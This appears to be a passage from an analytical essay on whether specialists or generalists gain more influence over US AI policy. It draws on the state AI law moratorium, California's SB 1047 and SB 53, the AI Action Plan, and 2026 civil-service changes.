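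The drafters also replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause" in the text that the parliamentarian approved, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). The first ruling came on the weekend of 21 June and freed the provision from the 60-vote threshold, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025).

Opponents then examined which money the conditions covered. The new text also seemed to put at risk the about $42 billion that the broadband programme already had. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the government could take back existing grants and restart them only if a state agreed to the pause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Cruz of holding the full $42 billion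 "hostage". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* reported that Cruz maintained that only states that took some of the $500 million would have to comply.

The parliamentarian reopened the question with a second ruling, which allowed the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to a statement by Senate Democrats in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Shared equally among 50 states, that is $10 million each. A state such as California could have refused the money and kept its laws with little effect on its budget.

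Procedural knowledge achieved quite a lot for both sides, though neither side's experts could add or take away votes. Cruz's staff, or whoever drafted for them, turned a provision that would probably have needed 60 votes into one that needed 50 plus the vice president's. Their opponents used the same rule to remove most of its force.

The coalition against the ban was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Even before the second ruling, some Republican senators, including John Cornyn of Texas, doubted the measure would pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*. Since all the Democrats opposed it, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

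One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was worried about state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have halved the pause to five years and exempted some of these laws. But the exemptions did not protect a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics said this would leave most of the exempted laws open to challenge. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

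That number makes opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision because by then it was certain to fail. In a close vote, the margin would have come from the handful of Republicans who sided with the Democrats.

Without the procedural experts on Cruz's side, the ban would probably have dropped out of the bill in June on a technical objection. Their work changed how the ban failed but did not save it. Without the coalition, a weak version would very likely have become law. Of the four decisions, this is the clearest case of political support mattering more than expertise, though the two were not fully separate. The claim about $42 billion came from people who had read the text carefully, and it gave senators from rural states a reason to care about a technology bill. The drafters' idea returned in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that again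 tied some broadband money to states' AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Eight days after the Senate vote, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, added new duties for the largest AI developers to a California bill called SB 53. His first attempt, SB 1047, had passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

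The outside groups behind a bill are easier to identify in California than in Washington, because the record lists organisations that propose a bill or lead the campaign for it as its sponsors. Sponsors often supply the first draft. The legislator's aides then decide which changes to accept, and lawyers in the legislature's drafting office put the text into legal form. SB 1047's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The latter two also sponsored SB 53, along with a new organisation, the Secure AI Project.

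SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a company whose failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster. Wiener's office accepted many amendments, including several that Anthropic had asked for, and dropped a proposed new state agency. Google, Meta, OpenAI and some prominent Democrats in Congress still opposed the bill.

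Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, even though a smaller model used in a dangerous setting might do more harm. The sponsors' answer was that only very large models then seemed likely to have the abilities that worried them, but this did not save the bill. A California governor's veto is nearly always final, and the legislature had not overridden one for more than forty years. The sponsors had written a detailed bill and won a majority for it, but they had not persuaded Newsom.

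On the day of the veto, Newsom announced he would seek advice from a group of experts. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who ran a foreign-policy think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report that June. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but they recommended that the state protect employees who report dangers, collect reports of serious incidents, and require companies to disclose their safety practices.

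Wiener's bill had until then dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His July amendments turned the working group's recommendations into duties:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | None |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required |
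| **Serious incidents** | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Penalties** | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million for each violation |

Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and the other large companies fought it less hard than they had fought SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

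Some of the outside experts worked on both bills. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on SB 1047 at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and on SB 53 at Encode. By the second campaign he knew which clauses had drawn criticism and why. An outside post was an advantage here because nobody in the governor's office could have openly pressed for a bill the governor had just vetoed.

The working group's leaders had broad reputations and no direct stake in Wiener's bill, and one of them had opposed it. When they recommended disclosure, the governor could support it without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. They were in effect brokers he had chosen himself, which probably made their advice easier for him to accept than the sponsors'.

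Newsom's announcement presented the law as building on the report he had commissioned, while the sponsors described it as the result of their two-year campaign. Both accounts can be true. Without the sponsors, there would probably have been no bill ready to amend within weeks of the report, and Newsom might have vetoed a second bill or asked for something weaker if the working group had not existed. Some kind of disclosure law was likely eventually, though, because he had promised in 2024 to work on the subject with the legislature.

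SB 53 affected the companies less than its passage after SB 1047's defeat suggests. The leading developers had already promised in 2024 to publish safety plans, and most had done so. SB 53 mainly made it illegal for them to ignore those plans. It left out the parts of SB 1047 that would have changed the companies' behaviour most, such as the audits.

### The AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. They published it on 23 July. It recommends more than 90 actions by federal agencies, on subjects from power lines to biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

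A small group of White House staff drafted the plan. Dean Ball, whose proposal for private certifiers was discussed earlier, joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025 and left in August. He has described himself as the plan's primary staff drafter, and The Wire China calls him a lead writer. The evidence is partly his own claim, but the timing fits, and neither Kratsios nor Sacks is likely to have written 90 recommendations alone.

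Ball was not a specialist as the 2023 post uses the term. He had worked at think tanks and written a newsletter on AI policy, covering topics ranging from state bills to robotics. He knew the whole debate well, and people in the administration already read him. Kalil got into the Clinton White House in a similar way.

He had four months at the White House and a plan due in three, so he had to rely on what he already knew. 80,000 Hours quotes him saying that the pressure of a working day there could go from heavy to unfathomable at a moment's notice. A public request for comments drew more than 10,000 responses. These gave the drafters plenty of ideas, but somebody still had to recognise the good ones quickly.

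The plan also shows that a drafter's own opinions may matter little. It contains nothing like the private certification that Ball had proposed. It also treats export controls as a matter of national security, while Ball thought they were really about economic competition. Soon after leaving, he told The Wire China that the idea that they exist to keep AI from the Chinese military is "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves".

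Other parts of the plan pleased people worried about AI risks more than they had expected from this administration. It calls for research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, government tests of frontier models, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The president had expressed no strong view on these technical subjects, so his aides were probably fairly free to decide what to propose. The public record doesn't show whether Ball, a colleague or one of the 10,000 commenters was responsible for any of these proposals.

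Trump began carrying out the plan on the day it appeared by signing orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI systems, and stop agencies from buying models the White House considered ideologically slanted. Within about ten weeks, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, citing the plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese AI.

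The recommendations on export controls did much worse. The plan proposed new restrictions on components for chipmaking equipment, which would extend the 2022 policy that Buchanan supports. "They just haven't done it yet," he told ChinaTalk in late 2025. Buchanan served the previous administration and might be expected to criticise this one, but several officials who had worked for Trump also told The Wire China that little was happening on export controls, and blamed the loss of expert staff. Kratsios had said in July that the most advanced chips should stay out of China. In December, Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip. The decision didn't quite contradict Kratsios, but readers of the plan would hardly have expected it.

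The parts that went fastest needed either a signature or an office that already had qualified staff. New controls on thousands of machine parts require engineers and export lawyers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had been losing both.

If Ball had turned the job down, there would still have been a plan, because the president had ordered one. It would almost certainly have covered energy, deregulation and competition with China. It is less certain that it would have included the sections on AI risk, and if Ball changed the plan much, it was probably there.

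### Four cases side by side

| Decision | Who wrote the text | What they knew | Their posts | Probable result without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip controls, 2022** | White House staff set the policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security drafted the rule | Chip supply chains, export law and how agencies reach agreement | Inside government, several after a think tank | Equipment controls anyway, but limits on AI chips perhaps a year or more later |
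| **Ban on state AI laws, 2025** | Probably Cruz's committee staff | The Byrd rule and broadband grants | Inside Congress | The ban fails earlier, on a technical objection |
| **SB 53, 2025** | Sponsoring groups, Wiener's aides and the legislature's lawyers | AI risk, state law and the history of SB 1047 | Mostly outside for the experts, inside for those who controlled the text | A later or weaker disclosure law |
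| **AI Action Plan, 2025** | A few White House staff, including Ball | The AI policy debate as a whole | Inside the White House | A similar plan, perhaps with less on AI risk |

Four cases are enough to show that something can happen. These show that researchers with narrow expertise can get into the White House and change a major policy, as Khan did, that outsiders can help write a law, and that someone with broad knowledge of a subject can draft a national plan within months of arriving. The cases also suggest that good drafting is not enough, because capable people drafted both SB 1047 and the ban on state laws, and both failed.

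These four decisions can't show which route works more often, because that would require counting everyone who tried each one. Other think-tank researchers wrote careful papers on AI between 2018 and 2021 and never heard from the White House, and many congressional aides worked on AI without affecting any law. Neither group appears in the table, which covers only important, well-documented decisions. The table could look the same even if specialists were twice as likely as generalists to have this much influence, say one in fifty compared with one in a hundred.

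The selection also favours people who speak publicly. Buchanan and Ball have given interviews, while the career officials who drafted the chip rule and the aides who rewrote the ban on state laws have mostly stayed silent. The record therefore probably overstates the influence of appointees and advocates and understates that of permanent staff. All four decisions are American, and in three of them the key people inside government worked for someone who already had roughly the same aims. A fairer test would start from a full list of AI rules and bills over several years, including dull ones and ones that failed, and ask the drafters of each where its main clauses came from.

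## How long expertise and position keep their value

Dean Ball spent four months in the White House, which happened to be when the administration wrote its AI Action Plan. If he had arrived in September 2025, he would have missed it. Saif Khan's paper on chipmaking equipment was two years old when the chip controls came out, and it might have been much less useful after another five years. The value of either route depends partly on timing, so people who expect the big decisions on AI at different times have reason to choose different careers.

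### Careers built around a few windows

In August 2026, a post on the forum that hosted the 2023 exchange argued that nearly all career advice assumes a stable world. In what the author calls normal mode, a person earns about two "impact points" a year for thirty years or more, so it makes sense to spend the first few years on credentials. The author thinks this no longer holds for AI policy, because AI may be able to automate AI research in about four years, with about a 10 per cent chance of this happening in one. On this view, most of what anyone achieves will come from a few windows of opportunity that nobody can reliably predict.

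The post therefore advises people to prepare broadly, work near the places where windows open, and stay free to move. It says a six-year doctorate makes sense in normal mode but not now. Its model is March 2020, when some of the people who mattered had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. The post doesn't say how many people were in each group.

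The case for a generalist post is weaker if people can acquire expertise quickly, and the author also reports seeing many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some policy niche within 12 months. Some subjects are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and others are narrow enough that a newcomer can read almost everything on them in a few months. This is encouraging for anyone following the 2023 advice. However, the evidence is limited to one person's acquaintances, and the author recommends studying the people who rose fast, which leaves out those who worked just as hard for a year without success.

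Fast learning also helps the expert's competitors. This matters more when a policy fight lasts longer than it takes to learn the subject. In the fight over state AI laws, the Senate voted to delete Cruz's rewritten text 26 days after its release. A newcomer who needed a year to learn the subject could not have caught up with someone who already knew the Byrd rule. The campaign that led from SB 1047 to SB 53 in California lasted about two years, long enough for a newcomer to learn the subject and compete. Competition from newcomers may explain why lobbyists who specialised earned no more when their issue boomed.

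### An early window and a late one

A rough calculation shows how much timing matters. Suppose only one decision counts, and the window for it opens at the end of either year 2 or year 8. The other assumptions are invented too:

- A specialist needs one year to master a niche, and then has a 2 per cent chance of changing the decision while the knowledge is current. Each year there is a one-in-five chance that the niche loses its value, for example because a president revokes the rule.
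- A generalist starts in a junior post, with a 0.5 per cent chance of changing the decision. Reaching a senior post takes six years, and half of those who try succeed. Half of those are then out of office when the late window opens. The rest have a 10 per cent chance of changing the decision. To keep things simple, everyone else has none.

| | Early window (year 2) | Late window (year 8) |
|---|---|---|
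| **Specialist who learns a new niche whenever the old one loses its value** | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| **Specialist who never switches** | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| **Generalist** | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The specialist who keeps learning has current knowledge about five-sixths of the time, since each year of study gives five years of use on average. This specialist does better than the generalist if the chance of an early window is above about 43 per cent, while a specialist who never switches does better only if it is above about 65 per cent.

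Other assumptions matter at least as much as the date the window opens. If a senior post gives only a 5 per cent chance of changing the decision, the specialist who keeps learning does better whether the window opens early or late. If competitors halve the specialist's chances, specialising is better only if an early window is more than about 85 per cent likely. Two people who agree about AI timelines could therefore disagree about careers because they disagree about how much power a senior official has or how crowded a niche will become.

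Reaching an influential government post can also take less or more than six years. A strong performer in Congress can do it in two or three, which removes much of the specialist's advantage if the window for influencing policy comes early. The White House usually takes longer. 80,000 Hours reports that most people arrive there with years of experience elsewhere, and that the security clearance most of the jobs require can take more than a year by itself.

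The calculation includes only one window, but new ones will open as often as once a month, according to the August post. Someone who does well in an early window may get a better job before the next, as Khan did when he moved from a think tank to the White House. That favours starting with a niche, at least for people willing to leave it. But a junior aide who has watched several bills fail may be much better prepared for the next bill than one would expect from a low starting figure.

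### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

A study of mathematicians suggests that a fast-moving field rewards specialists, whereas the August post recommends broad preparation because the field is moving fast. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union, which it dates to 1989, as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been well ahead in some subfields, but the government kept them from publishing abroad. After the collapse, their results reached the rest of the world almost at once. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague told him that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

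Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics before the Soviet collapse, and generalists as roughly the 10% of authors who had spread their papers most widely across subfields. They counted each paper as one plus the number of times later papers cited it.

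In subfields where the Soviet work added less, specialists' output by this measure fell by about 22 per cent relative to generalists'. In the most affected subfields, specialists gained 83 per cent on generalists compared with that baseline, which implies that their relative output there rose by a little over 40 per cent. Specialists in those subfields also attracted more collaborators. The pattern held among authors in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs from new arrivals probably doesn't explain it.

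This careful study applies only partly to policy. The Soviet results added to what specialists already knew, because a theorem stays proved, but a new president can cancel the policies a specialist knows about. Teodoridis and colleagues similarly caution that specialists may lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, because the foundations of their field change.

Governments have both amended and replaced AI policy rules. The chip rules of 2023 and November 2026 built on existing export regulations, so somebody who had mastered the 2022 version could learn the later ones faster than a newcomer. The 2023 reporting duty ended, and different offices handle its nearest successor. An advocate choosing a niche should therefore consider both how often its rules change and whether governments are likely to amend or replace them.

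The study's generalists were also quite narrow by the standards of a Senate office. A mathematician with ten papers split evenly between two subfields would have counted as a generalist. The closest policy equivalent might be a researcher who knows both chip controls and the rules on cloud computing. None of the mathematicians had to choose between research and a government post, so the results are relevant to how widely an outside researcher should read, but hardly relevant to whether to take a job in government.

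### How posts lose their value

Political posts have never lasted long. 80,000 Hours notes that most White House appointments end with the administration, if not much sooner. Someone who joined in December 2026 would have just over two years before the next inauguration. Congressional aides stay for about two years on average. Career civil servants were the main exception in Washington, but many senior ones lost their job protections in 2026.

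President Trump began this change on his first day back in office, reviving a plan from his first term. The government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then issued a rule for a new category of career jobs called Schedule Policy/Career. It covers posts that involve making or advocating policy and took effect on 9 March 2026. On 3 June Trump signed an order listing the first posts. The president can now dismiss the people in those posts at will. According to *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026), they also lost the right to appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

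*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counted more than 4,800 positions, held by about 8,000 people, in the order's 229-page appendix. OPM had earlier estimated that the category could cover as many as 50,000, so *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the move more restrained than expected. Agencies had a week to carry out the order (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*).

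The order mainly affects people with authority. According to OPM's director, 97 per cent of the positions are GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, or higher. Most of the exceptions are in the Office of Management and Budget, which 80,000 Hours considers one of the most promising White House offices for AI policy. That office transferred 137 positions and has 518 employees. The Commerce Department, which runs both chip export controls and the government's main AI testing centre, is among the five departments with the most positions on the list. Bednar found that many of the posts deal with hiring, purchasing or internal budgets, and warns that a listed title doesn't mean everyone who holds it lost protection.

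For an advocate, this makes it less worthwhile to spend years working up to a senior career post. A senior career official could previously expect to outlast a president who disliked their advice. Officials on the list now hold their jobs on terms closer to an appointee's, but they didn't come in with an administration that shares their aims. The 2025 order also allowed the removal of staff who fail to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability." Officials on the list who favor tighter AI rules than the president wants will have to judge whether arguing for them could count as such a failure, and many will presumably hold back.

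Unions and advocacy groups have sued, and the outcome is uncertain. Courts had paused some of the cases until the president named the posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges*. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that the new category strips career staff of protections that Congress gave them. Bednar adds that job protection may count as property, which the Constitution does not let the government take without notice and a hearing. He also thinks OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the public comments on its rule. There were more than 40,000, and 94 per cent opposed it. Judge Paul Friedman's April 2025 schedule gave the government 30 days to answer the amended complaint, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel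 Management*.

Bednar expects the challengers to face more hostility at the Supreme Court than in the lower courts. He also suspects that the administration started with senior posts because they are easier to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. If so, an advocate whose middle-ranking job is protected today could lose that protection later.

A separate dispute is over whether the Constitution lets the president dismiss career officials regardless of the civil service laws. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman, who sits on a lower federal court, rejected the administration's argument (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, thinks that recent rulings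 matter for other career staff who received similar termination letters. Chuzi represents fired employees, so he is probably reading the rulings generously. The rulings don't settle whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful, because that category rests on an exemption in the civil service laws.

The government has also changed how it hires employees and how it can remove them. AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, lists a suit over an essay question that asked job applicants to pick one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. A judge blocked the question in September 2026 for all but the lowest grades. In August the union challenged a rule that lets OPM declare a current employee unsuitable, order their agency to remove them, and then hear the appeal itself. That case was still at an early stage in the autumn.

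Departures also make an official's contacts less useful. Government Executive, the trade publication Wagner writes for, reported that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. An outside specialist who had spent years getting to know people at those agencies also lost some useful contacts there.

Knowledge of an agency can stay useful after the job ends. In November 2026, Government Executive reported on calls for former federal employees to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs. Someone who has lost a post at the Commerce Department may be more useful to a committee that oversees the department than a candidate who has worked only in Congress. That person would bring detailed knowledge gained inside government to a fairly general job.

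### How knowledge loses its value

Some parts of a specialist's knowledge last much longer than others. The computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order lasted about fifteen months before Trump revoked it in January 2025. The statute behind it, the Defense Production Act, dates from 1950. Knowing only the threshold was of very little use after the revocation, but someone who understood the statute could look for another use of it. This is a reason to learn where an office's powers come from before memorising its current rule, even though people will ask about the current rule.

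Old proposals can also become useful again. The August post argues that a pitch officials ignored in March might succeed in August because the audience has changed. The broadband condition in the failed ban on state AI laws returned in an executive order five months later. Someone who had stopped following the issue after the Senate vote would have had to catch up.

AI systems reduce the value of a different part of this knowledge. In minutes, they can now find the statute behind an agency's power, compare two versions of a rule, or follow a budget line through several years of documents, which used to take up much of junior specialists' time. Government is also trying to automate more of its work. In June 2026 Government Executive reported on a guide from the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for other agencies, on how agencies can cut, streamline and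 automate their work. The guide is evidence of intent, but agencies may be slow to follow it.

If AI cuts the time needed to master a niche from a year to a month, an expert's head start shrinks. A competitor who began on the first day of a two-month window would be ready halfway through it.

Easier research also changes what an outside expert can offer a legislator. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, free expert work is valuable because legislative offices are short of time. An aide who can get a competent first draft from a language model needs less of that work, though still some. Opponents can produce amendments just as easily, so the office may receive many more plausible drafts than it can consider. It will probably give more weight to who sent each one, which favours people the aide already trusts.

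AI does much less to replace knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which official will object to a proposal or why an earlier attempt failed. People learn these things by working in an office or by talking to those who do. As published knowledge becomes easier to obtain, unwritten knowledge makes up more of what an expert can offer, and people inside government can acquire it more easily.

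A government post gives only some protection from automation. If a law names the official who must grant a licence, an AI system can draft the decision, but the official must still make it unless the law changes. Most generalist staff have no such power. Aides spend much of their day summarising documents and preparing briefings, which are among the easiest tasks to automate with a language model. Their remaining protection is their superior's trust, which in Congress can end with the next election.

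### Who checks the AI's work

Grama and Thomas make the main counterargument, that officials need to know their subject well enough to "sense-check" a language model's output. They give no examples of officials who missed an error, but the argument is still plausible. How much it favors specialists depends on the kind of error.

An omission is harder to catch than an invented section number, which anyone can look up. The commenter who answered the patent question in 2023 left out the government's power to keep an application secret, and a language model could do the same. An official who had never heard of that power would have no reason to ask about it, though a second model might mention it.

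As models improve, they will probably make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may take more expertise to spot. One good specialist could then check work that used to occupy several people. This would help someone with ten years in export control more than someone who has read about it for a year, though there might be fewer jobs for both. Training such specialists could also become harder, because people have usually learned a subject by doing the routine research that AI now does.

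An outside expert also has few chances to do this checking. Officials rarely circulate a draft memo outside government before a decision, and an error in it may never become public. A colleague who knows the subject and sees the memo in time is best placed to catch the error. To do this, a specialist needs a government post, or at least an official who will call them before sending the memo to the minister.
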